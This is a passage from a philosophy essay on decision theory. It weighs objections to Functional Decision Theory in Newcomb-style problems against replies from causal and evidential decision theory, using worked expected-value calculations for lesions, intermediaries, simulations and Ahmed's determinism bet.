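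A variant of Murder Lesion shows why an agent between the lesion and the missed shot needn't matter. Suppose that the lesion has no effect on anyone's hands, but a palace doctor recognises those who have it and secretly bends the sights of their guns. An agent now causes the misses, but the people who deliberate still have a 20% chance of missing, and FDT still tells them to shoot.

The same paper draws the opposite kind of graph for Psychopath Button. In this case, pressing a button would kill all psychopaths, and the agent is confident that only a psychopath would press it. She would like a world without psychopaths but strongly prefers staying alive. The paper treats being a psychopath as a matter of what a person would do in various circumstances. Her decision function determines what she would do, and therefore whether she is a psychopath, so under FDT she should not press. The paper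 notes that one could instead treat psychopathy like the murder lesion, as something that partly controls her actions. Calling something a trait or a condition therefore doesn't settle whether it depends on the agent's decision function or influences her actions.

### What S is, and how the intermediary reads it

Heighn's reply is right if S is something like a gene that nudges people towards one-boxing, which is a natural reading because MacAskill compares S to a lesion. Such a gene reveals very little about how a particular person will reason. The intermediary knows the gene's effect because she has seen what other carriers did.

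But S could be something much richer, such as the complete state of a person's brain an hour before she chooses. That state would also be upstream of her choice and cause her to one-box or two-box. Whatever the predictor examines in Newcomb's problem is upstream of the choice too, since a forecast has to rely on something that already exists. If being upstream were enough to justify two-boxing, followers of FDT would have to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well.

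The clearest example is an agent that is a computer program, with S as its source code. The code exists before it runs, and it causes the choice. When a follower of FDT supposes that her decision function had a different output, she imagines the same code giving a different result. Anyone else who ran that code correctly would also have got the different result. So an intermediary's forecast can depend on the decision even though S does not.

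This exposes a gap in Heighn's argument. He infers that because S doesn't depend on the person's decision, the intermediary's report doesn't either. That follows if she compares S with a list, but not if she uses S to work out what the person will decide, because she then goes through the same reasoning as the person.

FDT's advice therefore depends on how the intermediary uses S, as well as on what S is. An intermediary with a complete brain scan might notice only that one region is large, and remember that people with a large region tend to one-box. An intermediary with the source code might notice only the language the code is written in. Neither has worked out anything about how this agent decides, and FDT recommends two-boxing against both. If either instead traces the agent's reasoning to its conclusion, it has the kind of representation that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Newcomb's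 predictor, and FDT recommends one-boxing.

However, a forecast based on records of other people can still depend on the decision. Suppose S determines the choices of 40% of people, who take one box if they have S and both if they don't. The other 60% all use the agent's own decision function. The intermediary looks up what earlier people did, and fills a person's box if most of those who matched that person in having or lacking S took one box.

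If the function outputs one-boxing, everyone with S and 60% of those without it take one box, so the intermediary fills every box. If it outputs two-boxing, only 40% of those with S take one box and nobody else does, so the intermediary fills none. The output changes the contents of a person's box by $1,000,000, though the intermediary has never examined that person's reasoning. A follower of FDT should take one box here. She would have to ask how far the people in the records reason as she does. She couldn't learn this from a description of the intermediary's method.

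### Mechanised causal graphs

These differences are easier to state in the notation of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), which gives each variable in a causal graph a companion that represents the mechanism behind it. The companion of the agent's choice, D, is D̃, the rule by which she chooses. The companion of the prediction, P, is P̃, the mechanism that produces it. The graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from D̃ to P̃, because how the predictor forecasts her choice depends on how she decides.

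With U for the agent's winnings and E for an expected value, the three theories compare the following quantities when nothing about the boxes' contents has been revealed:

- EDT: E[U | D = *d*]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = *d*)]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = *d̃*)]

An agent who follows CDT sets D directly. This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so she can learn nothing about P from her choice. An agent who follows FDT sets D̃ instead, which affects U both through her choice and through P̃ and P to the contents of the box.

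The same graph can represent an intermediary. If the intermediary knows about a gene only from independent records, S has an arrow to P and another to the agent's behaviour, but there is no arrow from D̃ to P̃ or P. Setting D̃ then changes the agent's choice but not what is in the box, so FDT recommends two-boxing. If she instead works out how the agent will decide, there is an arrow from D̃ to P̃, and FDT recommends one-boxing if her forecast is accurate enough. That arrow is the same whether the predictor is a person or a machine.

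Source code makes the graph harder to draw. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical code. "Changing the agent's decision rule" could mean changing the physical result of compiling her own copy. Her twin would then be unaffected, and the shared code would be a common cause of what both do. It could also mean changing how that code compiles everywhere, in which case her twin's rule changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph based on the second reading "logical-causal", and they use such graphs to define FDT.

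An intermediary who forecasts by running a copy of the agent's code is in the same position as the twin. In a physical graph, the code is a common cause of the choice and the forecast, just as a lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer. The extra arrow appears only in the logical-causal graph. Critics find the reply unconvincing partly because it relies on a distinction that is clear to someone who already accepts subjunctive dependence but doesn't appear in a physical graph.

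### Where the switch remains

On this reply, FDT's advice does not switch when an intermediary is added to a lesion or gene case, contrary to what MacAskill expected. The reply also answers his example of a series of increasingly well-informed clerks, provided that S reveals only a tendency and the clerks rely on independent records. A clerk can't work out a person's reasoning from one gene, no matter how clever she is.

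The line of clerks becomes a problem again if S is a whole brain state. The first clerk might check the scan for a single feature, while the last follows the person's thoughts to their conclusion. FDT recommends two-boxing with the first and one-boxing with the last, so its advice must switch somewhere between them. The same switch would occur along a line of machines running more and more detailed software.

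The reply is even weaker against the argument in which S itself turns into a predictor. Defenders are right that becoming more like an agent doesn't make S relevant to FDT. But MacAskill's series ends with something that closely resembles a predictor making predictions. In the version with the lump of tissue, the person's decision function makes no difference to the box in the first case and a large difference in the last. A follower of FDT who two-boxes in the first case and one-boxes in the last must change her answer at some cell in between.

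## Reply: every theory that maximises expected value switches somewhere

Some defenders of FDT accept that its advice must change at some point as S turns into a predictor, but deny that this counts against the theory. Abram Demski and a commenter called Vaniver argued in comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that any theory that ranks options by expected value, including CDT and EDT, will change its advice suddenly somewhere in a series of nearly identical cases.

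### Hotels and insurance

Vaniver, the commenter who had asked MacAskill what graph he had in mind, gave the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels while the more expensive one changes its price in imperceptible steps. Suppose, for example, that the hotels are equally comfortable, that one costs $100 a night, and that the other starts at $110 and gets a cent cheaper every day. The traveller stays at the first hotel until the second one's price drops below $100, and then she moves. Nobody would call her irrational for switching hotels over a one-cent change.

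Vaniver's other example is insurance against an event whose probability varies smoothly. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a policy costs $500 and covers a loss of $50,000. Someone who cares only about the average result should buy it once the loss is more than 1% likely. The expected payout is $5 less than the price at 0.99% and $5 more at 1.01%.

All three decision theories can switch their advice abruptly, because each picks the act with the highest expected value. Expected values can change gradually, but there is no option halfway between taking one box and taking both, so if one-boxing starts out slightly worse and gradually becomes better, the recommendation changes all at once. Demski asked MacAskill whether expected utility theory itself was in trouble because it ranks an act worth 1 above an act worth 0.999, when a very small change could reverse the ranking.

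A traveller could avoid the sudden switch by tossing a weighted coin each night and gradually shifting the odds towards the cheaper hotel. But she would then sometimes pay more for an equally good room, and the only benefit would be that her choices changed gradually.

MacAskill's premise was about tiny physical changes, not changes in prices or probabilities, but physical examples are easy to find. Suppose a climber's rope frays fibre by fibre. She should trust it when one fibre has gone but not when only one is left, so the right advice changes at some fibre. The premise is therefore false as a general principle, and MacAskill would have to explain why it holds for S in particular.

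### How much dependence is enough

Neither Demski nor Vaniver calculated where FDT would switch in Newcomb's problem. The calculation is short, and it shows that little is at stake near the switch. From here on, figures without a named source are illustrative.

Let *d*, the *degree of dependence*, be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent's decision function outputs one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full if the function outputs two-boxing. Under FDT, one-boxing is worth the first probability times $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth the second probability times $1,000,000, plus $1,000. Subtracting gives:

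advantage of one-boxing under FDT = *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

For a lesion, *d* is 0 and the advantage is −$1,000. For the 99% accurate predictor, *d* is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the advantage is $979,000, which matches the difference between the two values Yudkowsky and Soares calculate. The advantage is zero when *d* is 0.001. A follower of FDT should therefore take one box if her output changes the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points.

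EDT has a threshold of the same kind, but it depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability *a* about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the evidential calculation gives:

advantage of one-boxing under EDT = (2*a* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is zero when *a* is 0.5005. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dispute between the two conceptions of rationality arises even when the agent thinks the predictive process does little better than chance.

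Both thresholds are low because the million is a thousand times larger than the sure gain. With $500,000 in the transparent box, they move a long way:

| | $1,000 in the transparent box | $500,000 in the transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| FDT recommends one-boxing if *d* is above | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| EDT recommends one-boxing if accuracy is above | 50.05% | 75% |

If the predictor's accuracy comes entirely from dependence on the agent's decision function, *d* equals 2*a* − 1 and the two theories switch at the same place. They switch at different places when some of the accuracy comes from a lesion, a birthplace or anything else that her output can't affect.

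The table also suggests that the switch can depend on how much money is at stake. A follower of FDT might take one box against a certain clerk when the other box holds $1,000, and both boxes against the same clerk when it holds $500,000. Her view of what the clerk is doing is the same in both cases, but in the second, the money she would give up is worth more to her than a small influence on a large prize. MacAskill describes the switch as the point where a process stops being a lesion and starts being a predictor, but if *d* rises gradually along the series, there need be no such point.

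Lewis's paper describes a version of the problem without a predictor. Two prisoners can each take a thousand dollars, and each one who declines it causes the other to receive a million. Suppose one of them follows FDT and thinks there is some chance that the other reasons exactly as she does, and that otherwise his choice is unrelated to hers. That chance is then *d*, since his choice varies with her output only if they share a decision function. She should decline the thousand if the chance is above one in a thousand. If she could take $500,000 instead, she should decline it only if the chance is above one half.

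### A box that a predictor might have filled

A third commenter on MacAskill's essay imagined an agent who doesn't know whether she faces a lesion or a predictor. As the probability of a lesion rises, one-boxing gets worse relative to two-boxing, and at some point two-boxing becomes the better option.

In the usual box problem, suppose that with probability *p* a 99% accurate simulator of the agent's reasoning determined whether the opaque box was full. Otherwise, a process that reads S determined this, and S matches people's choices equally well. The agent can't tell which it was. Her output changes the chance of a full box by 0.98 if it was the simulator, but has no effect if it was the process that reads S. So *d* is 0.98*p*, and the advantage of one-boxing is $980,000 × *p* − $1,000.

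| Probability that the simulator filled the box | Advantage of one-boxing under FDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.00101 | −$10.20 |
| 0.00103 | $9.40 |
| 0.01 | $8,800 |
| 0.5 | $489,000 |
| 1 | $979,000 |

(As in the earlier lesion cases, the figures cover only the cases in which her deliberation determines what she does, and *p* is the simulator's probability in those cases.)

FDT's advice changes when *p* is 1/980, or about 0.00102. Someone who makes the wrong choice when *p* is just below or just above that value loses about $10, on an expected payoff of roughly $500,000. If the transparent box holds $500,000, the advice changes when *p* is about 0.51, and a wrong choice near that value loses just as little.

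This calculation also weakens MacAskill's complaint that FDT would recommend two-boxing against most predictors. He may be right about how most predictors work. But under FDT, an agent who knows only that a predictor is 99% accurate should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 980 chance that it models her reasoning, rather than using something like a gene or a birthplace. The complaint still stands when she knows the predictor's method, or when the prizes are closer in size.

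### A coin that changes CDT's advice

A critic might notice that only FDT's advice changes as *p* rises. EDT recommends one-boxing throughout, and CDT recommends two-boxing throughout.

Demski answered that CDT has switches of its own in other series of problems. Two problems that EDT treats as the same can differ in causal structure, so CDT values the options differently. Demski imagined an agent who is unsure which structure she is in, where a coin decides which. A small adjustment to the coin can then change CDT's advice without changing, overall, what the agent's choice is evidence for.

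Suppose that if the coin lands tails, the process that reads S has either filled the opaque box or left it empty before the agent chooses. If it lands heads, the box stays empty until she has chosen. An attendant watches her choice and then tries to put in the million if she took one box and nothing if she took both, but makes a mistake 1% of the time. The agent must choose without seeing how the coin landed, and she collects her winnings later.

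The coin makes no difference to a follower of EDT, since 99% of boxes match the choices either way. It matters to a follower of CDT because her act affects the money only if the coin lands heads. If *r* is the probability of heads, one-boxing has for her an expected advantage of $980,000 × *r* − $1,000. She takes both boxes if *r* is 0.00101 and one box if *r* is 0.00103.

Someone who accepts EDT could object to CDT's switch in almost the same words that MacAskill uses against FDT. They could say that hardly anyone's winnings depend on the adjustment to the coin and the statistics are the same as before, yet CDT suddenly gives different advice. Causal decision theorists would reply that the coin affects how likely the choice is to influence the money, which is exactly what a person ought to care about. A follower of FDT says the same about dependence on her decision function. Demski concluded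 that MacAskill's real dissatisfaction with FDT had nothing to do with discontinuity, unless MacAskill found CDT and EDT equally implausible.

This reply seems right as an answer to the complaint about a change of choice. But in the hotel, insurance and coin examples, the advantage of one option over the other changes only slightly at each step, so the examples don't apply to a theory whose valuations change abruptly.

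### From −$1,000 to $979,000 in one step

Each case in MacAskill's series contains one definite physical process, slightly different from the one before, rather than a coin toss between a lesion and a predictor. Whether FDT's valuations change smoothly along the series depends on whether *d* does.

Suppose that it doesn't, because a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't. What Yudkowsky and Soares write about systems that compute the same function can be read this way, although they also allow for weaker connections. On the all-or-nothing reading, at some point changing a single cell makes the lump of tissue count as running the algorithm. That change raises *d* from 0 to 0.98, and the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000.

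That is a jump in value, and the comparison with hotels does not justify it. The traveller changes hotels over a cent because she is nearly indifferent between them. If she thought one hotel $1,000 worse than the other on Monday and $979,000 better on Tuesday, a one-cent discount would not explain the change. A mistake also costs much more here, because an agent who misjudges the line by one cell and takes both boxes just beyond it gives up $979,000 in expectation instead of a few dollars.

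Changing the stakes shows which kind of switch a version of FDT has. If dependence grows gradually, putting more money in the transparent box moves the switch further along the series. If dependence is all or nothing, the switch stays at the same cell whether that box holds $1 or $900,000. With $1,000 in the box, the advantage of one-boxing goes from −$1,000 to $979,000 at that cell, and with $500,000 it goes from −$500,000 to $480,000. A switch that stays in place over such a wide range of stakes does look like the metaphysical border that MacAskill finds incredible.

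His wording suggests that he had such a border in mind. If so, Demski and Vaniver refuted his claim about tiny changes and choices but did not address his underlying concern.

A defender might try to soften the jump by pointing out that nobody knows where the border is. Suppose there are 1,000 clerks, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the first who counts as running her algorithm. She gives the *n*th clerk an *n* in 1,000 chance of being past the border. One-boxing has an expected advantage of $980 × *n* − $1,000, which rises by only $980 from one clerk to the next. The advantage is −$20 with the first clerk and $960 with the second, so she starts taking one box at the second. If the transparent box held $500,000, she would start at the 511th.

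So a sensible follower of FDT might never act as though there were a jump, even if there is one. This helps somewhat in practice, but only while she doesn't know exactly where the border lies. A critic can point out that if she learned this, FDT's advice to her would jump again. MacAskill would also question whether there is a border to know about, since he denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs.

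### Wires, votes and certainty

Another defence is that CDT's valuations jump too. Suppose that pressing a button costs $1,000 and sends a signal along a wire to a machine, which has a 98% chance of paying out $1,000,000 if it receives the signal and otherwise pays nothing. While the wire is intact, a follower of CDT values pressing the button at $979,000 more than not pressing it. If someone cuts the wire, she values pressing it at $1,000 less. Suppose someone instead removes the wire's atoms one at a time. If the wire is always either connected or cut, the removal of one atom changes the value of pressing by $980,000.

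Real wires probably don't behave like this. As a wire gets thinner, its signal weakens, and electrical noise makes it partly a matter of chance whether the machine detects the signal. If the chance of a payout fell evenly from 98% to zero over the last 10,000 atoms, each atom would be worth $98. The value of pressing would fall steeply but without a jump, and the advice would change when that chance fell below one in a thousand.

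Chance doesn't smooth every change in value. A machine in a deterministic world could have an exact threshold, and an agent who knew its workings completely would see the value of pressing collapse at one particular atom. Similarly, in an election, a voter would know that her vote decided the result if she knew the other votes were tied, and that it made no difference if she knew one candidate was two votes ahead. Usually the value of voting doesn't jump between these cases, because she doesn't know the count, just as the follower of FDT doesn't know where the border falls among the clerks.

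EDT has a stranger discontinuity, and ignorance of the mechanism doesn't remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT can't calculate the value of an act that she is certain she won't perform, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero. Their version of EDT excludes such acts. If she gives herself one chance in a billion of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, she calculates that one-boxing is $979,000 better and takes one box. If she is completely certain that she will take both, two-boxing is the only option left, so she takes both. The advantage of one-boxing stays at $979,000 as her certainty grows, until she is completely certain and can no longer calculate it.

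An evidential decision theorist can reply that nobody who is still deliberating should be completely certain of what she will do. This restriction is reasonable, and it keeps the agent from reaching the discontinuity, but the discontinuity remains in the formula.

A jump in value is therefore not enough to refute a decision theory. People accept CDT's jumps in the wire and election cases because the small change makes a large difference to what the act causes. Pressing the button usually produces a million dollars when the last atom is in place but produces nothing without it, and anyone could check this by pressing the button several times in each condition.

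A defender of all-or-nothing dependence would need to find a difference of that size between two neighbouring cells in the lump of tissue. It would have to lie in what the boxes would have held if the decision function's output had been different, because 99% of the actual boxes match the choices on both sides of the border. She would then have to explain why one cell, which reproduces only a tiny part of the agent's deliberation, accounts for almost all of this difference.

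## How causal and evidential decision theory treat the same cases

Across MacAskill's series of cases, CDT and EDT each give a constant answer only under certain assumptions about what the agent knows, and some versions of both theories switch. This weakens an objection that critics of FDT could make, that its rivals are at least consistent because CDT seems to recommend two-boxing throughout and EDT one-boxing throughout.

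### Two boxes from one end to the other

A causal decision theorist only needs to know whether a mechanism lets her act influence what the box holds. Her act can't influence the contents at any stage of the series, whether S is a lump of tissue or a faithful model of her reasoning.

Nozick argued for this view by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the agent knows he would advise taking both boxes whatever he sees. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a version in which the adviser is the agent herself with better information. If she knew what was in the box, she would take both, and it seems she should defer to the choice she would make if she knew more. The argument works equally well in cases involving a lesion, a clerk or a simulator.

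Lewis's 1979 paper on the prisoners' dilemma helps to explain why CDT treats a lesion and a predictor alike. In the dilemma, the other prisoner's choice takes the place of a prediction. Lewis held that a Newcomb problem needs only a "potentially predictive process", one whose result somebody could use to predict the choice, whether or not anyone does. A lesion that tracks people's choices seems to fit that description as well as a brain scan does.

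### What a felt desire reveals

An evidential decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem as long as her choice is evidence about the box's contents, given everything else she knows. In many lesion cases, given what else she knows, her choice would not be evidence about whether she has the lesion.

In Nozick's own example, which Neal describes, a certain gene draws people towards academic life and also makes them terribly ill in middle age. Someone who may have inherited the gene is deciding whether to go to graduate school. If the gene works by making her want to go, she gets the bad news before she decides, when she notices how much she wants to go, and staying away won't improve her prospects. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence" of EDT, the tickle being the felt desire.

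In the box version, suppose that everyone with S feels inclined to take one box, everyone without it feels inclined to take both, and 99% of people act on their inclination. The totals for 10,000 people are the same as before. But someone who notices an inclination to take one box knows that she has S and that her box is full. Of the 5,000 people in her position, 4,950 take one box and 50 take both, and all of them find the million. Under EDT, one-boxing is now worth $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she takes both. Someone who notices the other inclination compares $0 with $1,000 and also takes both. The original lesion case avoided this result only by stipulating that people couldn't tell by introspection how S had affected them.

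Introspection has to be very good for the defence to work at these stakes. Suppose a person can misread her own pull, and her mistakes have nothing to do with what she goes on to choose. Whichever pull she thinks she feels, the figures are:

| Chance that she reads her pull correctly | Advantage of one-boxing under EDT |
|---|---|
| 50% | $979,000 |
| 90% | about $914,500 |
| 99% | about $498,900 |
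| 99.99% | about $8,800 |
| 99.999% | about −$11 |

EDT's advice changes when the rate at which the agent misreads herself crosses about 1 in 100,000. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the threshold would be about 1 in 100. So EDT's advice can change just because the agent comes to know herself slightly better, even if the lesion, the boxes and everyone's winnings stay the same.

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended this defence. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains his view that a common cause can affect a person's acts only through their beliefs and desires. Even without a felt tickle, a person can know what they believe and want. Eells argued that once they take this knowledge (a "metatickle") into account, their act gives them no further evidence about the common cause. An evidential decision theorist who accepts this argument smokes and also takes both boxes against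 Newcomb's predictor, and so agrees with CDT in every case in the series.

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, thinks the tickle defence has limits. In a passage on the prisoners' dilemma that Neal quotes, Ahmed imagines two people who share a chancy mechanism of deliberation. One of them may know her beliefs, her desires and even which way she is leaning, but she can find out what she will decide only by deciding. Her decision is therefore still evidence about her partner's.

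If Ahmed is right, an evidential decision theorist who introspects can change her answer partway along the series. At one end, the tissue gives her an urge, which she notices, and she takes both boxes. At the other end, the tissue has already run through her reasoning, and she takes one box because she can't tell from anything she notices beforehand how that reasoning will end. Her choices follow the same pattern as FDT's advice, but she doesn't appeal to subjunctive dependence. MacAskill could also ask her which cell made the difference. She would answer that the evidence provided by her choice grew slightly stronger with each cell until it outweighed $1,000.

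### A lesion that acts on the decision rule

The tickle defence also fails if a lesion affects how people decide but not what they desire. Ahmed considers this possibility absurd. A realistic lesion would make people smoke more whether or not they had heard of it. CDT and EDT give the same advice to people who haven't heard of it, so a lesion that only made people favour one of the theories wouldn't affect how much those people smoked.

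Neal answers with a story in which everyone has heard of the correlation. At one time everyone believed, wrongly, that smoking and cancer were correlated although neither caused the other. They all wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained. Researchers then found that smokers did get cancer more often. A randomized trial of smoking showed no difference in cancer rates, so smoking wasn't the cause. Interviews showed no difference in what smokers and abstainers believed or wanted. The remaining explanation is a lesion that makes people prone both to cancer and to a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Neal admits that the story is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual one.

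Eells had a different objection, that a lesion couldn't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this is true only of people who have made no mistakes about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people keep making them for decades. His reply seems right, because a population of perfect reasoners would rule out Newcomb's problem too.

In Neal's story, no tickle comes before the decision. Choosing to smoke is itself evidence of a higher cancer risk, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, while CDT recommends smoking. Neal sides with CDT. He asks the reader to imagine noticing that people who seem to decide rationally get cancer more often than people who seem to decide badly. Even then, hardly anyone would decide badly on purpose to avoid cancer. An evidential decision theorist can accept that and still abstain, because she thinks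 abstaining is the rational choice. Neal concedes that he is relying on intuition here.

Neal also asks whether a person in this story should pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion. A follower of CDT wouldn't pay, because she will smoke whatever the result. Neal thinks EDT would recommend paying and then smoking regardless, which he finds clearly irrational.

Whether EDT recommends paying for the test depends on what paying would be evidence of. Followers of CDT never pay, so paying might be a sign that a person follows EDT and lacks the lesion. In that case, with the usual figures, paying and then smoking would be worth about $991,000 less the fee, compared with $990,000 for abstaining. But if paying is no evidence either way and half the population has the lesion, being tested and then smoking is worth only $501,000, so a follower of EDT should refuse the test even if it is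 free. That is odd in another way, since she would be turning down free information because of what she would do once she had it.

Ahmed has replied to a similar argument about a predictor that reads a gene. He argues that a person's acts are symptoms of what is in the box before the test but not after it. She therefore faces two different problems and may reasonably answer them differently. He says that insisting the change matters only if she also learns something about what her acts cause begs the question against EDT. If he is right, Nozick's argument from the silent friend isn't decisive either, because the friend's advice suits someone who can see the money.

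### Predictors that sort people into groups

Neal works out in detail how a predictor could rely on ordinary statistical patterns. The predictor could sort people into categories, by height or brain size for example, and check how often people in each category take one box.

In one example of Newcomb's problem, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the more common choice in each group, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can make both figures about 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

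The predictor has to be somewhat dishonest to get her data, because people's answers to hypothetical questions don't reliably show what they would do with real money. She has to convince a first group that she already has a certain accuracy and watch what they choose. She then adjusts the claim and tries again until she can achieve the accuracy she advertises. After that, she can tell participants the truth.

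If the predictor is 77% accurate and a participant doesn't know her group, one-boxing is worth $770,000 under EDT and two-boxing $231,000. If she knows her group and the predictor's method, EDT recommends taking both boxes. Her box is certainly full if she is in the smaller group and has a 13.9% chance of being full if she is in the larger one, whatever she does, so in either case taking both gains her $1,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box only while she lacks this information, even though she would take both whichever group she learned she was in. Neal thinks this shows that she should have taken both from the start.

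Neal offers an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, which he hopes will make the causal argument for taking both boxes easier to accept. The predictor samples a population to work out which choice most people make, then puts $1 million in every opaque box if most people take one box and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80%, but not which choice it favours. Someone who starts with even odds and considers herself typical will be 80% confident, after choosing, that most people chose as she did. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 to her and two-boxing $201,000. But every participant finds the same thing in the opaque box, so anyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than anyone who takes one.

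Lewis treated each prisoner in the prisoners' dilemma as a rough simulation of the other. Neal objects that one prisoner's choice would "predict" the choice of any similar person equally well, so it isn't a prediction about anyone in particular. A follower of FDT needn't find this objection decisive, because enough of those similar people might share her decision function.

In Neal's last example of this kind, a predictor guesses the choices of people in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, and is right 80% of the time. The two groups differ in religion, food and reading, and perhaps in how they approach the puzzle. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and nobody knows which of these differences affects the choice. Neal argues that anyone who knew all the causal connections would take both boxes, just as anyone who understood the lesion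 would smoke. Since this is true whatever the connections are, he concludes that a person who doesn't know them should also take both. He suspects that people take one box partly because the real causes would be too numerous to picture.

Many people do take one box in such cases. In a 1992 experiment, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so we can infer little from it about careful choices over large sums. But the result suggests that two-boxing isn't obvious to everyone, even when the predictor uses only patterns in past behaviour.

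Neal's argument is unlikely to persuade Ahmed, who denies that an uninformed person should do something just because a better-informed person would do it. The argument is consistent with FDT, which also recommends two-boxing when the categories don't depend on how the agent decides.

### When the chooser might be the simulation

Neal's answer changes when the predictor is almost never wrong. A person's choice might depend on a chance memory, or on a pencil lead that breaks halfway through a calculation. Categories can't account for such details, so he thinks near-perfect accuracy requires simulating the participant's thoughts and surroundings. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but Neal guesses that a good approximation is possible in principle, though some people would remain hard to predict.

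Neal assumes that a mind depends on what a brain does rather than what it is made of, so that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. The simulated person would then have the same thoughts as the real one, and neither could tell which she was. Lewis had suggested predicting his own choice by building an atom-for-atom replica of himself and seeing what it did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis didn't consider whether he might be the replica.

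For a follower of CDT, this possibility changes the problem. If she is the real person, taking one box costs $1,000, as it always did. But if she is the simulation, nobody has filled the real box yet, and her choice will cause the predictor to fill it or leave it empty. Suppose she cares about the real person's money in either case, and let *s* be her credence that she is the simulation. Then:

advantage of one-boxing under CDT = *s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000

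Neal sets *s* at one half, which gives one-boxing an advantage of $499,500 regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, or about $989,000 for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The EDT figure is nearly twice as large because a follower of EDT also counts her choice as evidence of what her counterpart will do.

Under CDT, one-boxing is better once *s* exceeds 1/1,001. With $500,000 in the transparent box, *s* would have to exceed one third. This version of CDT therefore also switches its advice along MacAskill's series. At the lesion end, the agent has no reason to doubt that she is the person in the room. As the tissue reproduces more of her thinking, she may begin to wonder whether she is the simulation, and one chance in a thousand is enough to change her choice. Neal's causal decision theorist thus agrees with a follower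 of FDT at both ends of the series, taking two boxes in the lesion case and one in the faithful simulation case.

The switch could even involve a jump in value. Suppose the tissue became conscious at one particular cell, and the agent knew which. At that cell, her credence *s* would rise from zero to one half, and the advantage of one-boxing would rise from −$1,000 to $499,500. In practice nobody knows where consciousness begins, so her credence would probably rise more gradually. But a causal decision theorist who reasons like this can't dismiss FDT merely because it draws a line between physical systems that differ only slightly.

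Bentham's Bulldog had already rejected the appeal to simulations when defenders of FDT made it. He objected that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the agent knows she is the real person because she is conscious. He also objected that decision theorists usually assume agents are self-interested, and a self-interested simulation would have no reason to earn a million dollars for a stranger outside the computer.

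In response to the first objection, Neal accepts that if a detailed simulation had no inner life, he would treat it like a prediction from categories and take both boxes. A thought experiment can legitimately stipulate that the simulation has no inner life, but a person who really faced such a predictor would need to be very sure of this before taking both boxes. Suppose she thinks that, if the simulation is conscious, she is as likely to be the simulation as the real person. She should then take one box if she gives the simulation more than about a 0.2% chance of being conscious.

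Neal resists the second objection. The simulation has almost the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure that it isn't her, so he finds a complete lack of sympathy bizarre. He also doubts that such selfishness is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense might have no reason to care about her own future. This second reply seems too quick, since many philosophers think that a person stands in a closer relation to her own future self than to a copy. But his case for one-boxing requires only slight sympathy. With *s* at one half, CDT recommends one-boxing if the simulation values a dollar for the real person at more than a tenth of a cent. Neal agrees that CDT recommends two-boxing if the simulation places no value on her money.

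FDT and this version of CDT differ when the simulator is unconscious. If it reproduces the agent's reasoning, it still computes her decision function, so a follower of FDT takes one box. A follower of CDT takes both, because she is conscious and so knows she isn't inside the simulator. Her choice depends on whether the simulator has experiences, which many people would find a stranger thing to care about than whether it reproduces her reasoning. She can reply that experience matters only because it bears on where she is, and so on what her choice will cause.

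Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations of the participant and predicts the choice that most of them make. If participants may choose at random, the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one. Neal uses this small gain to reject the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice.

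### If the choice is already determined

On Kment's theory, neither CDT nor EDT is right in general. Kment starts from a bet that Ahmed devised as a counterexample to CDT. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or leave it down, and the payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guaranteed that she would leave it down.

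| | Yesterday guaranteed that she leaves it down | Yesterday did not guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Leaves it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If she raises her arm, yesterday's events can't have guaranteed that she would leave it down, so she is certain to lose $1. If she leaves it down, she is certain to win $1. But her choice doesn't affect what happened yesterday, and raising her arm pays $9 more in each column. Standard versions of CDT therefore tell her to raise it and accept a sure loss. Kment agrees with Ahmed that this is wrong.

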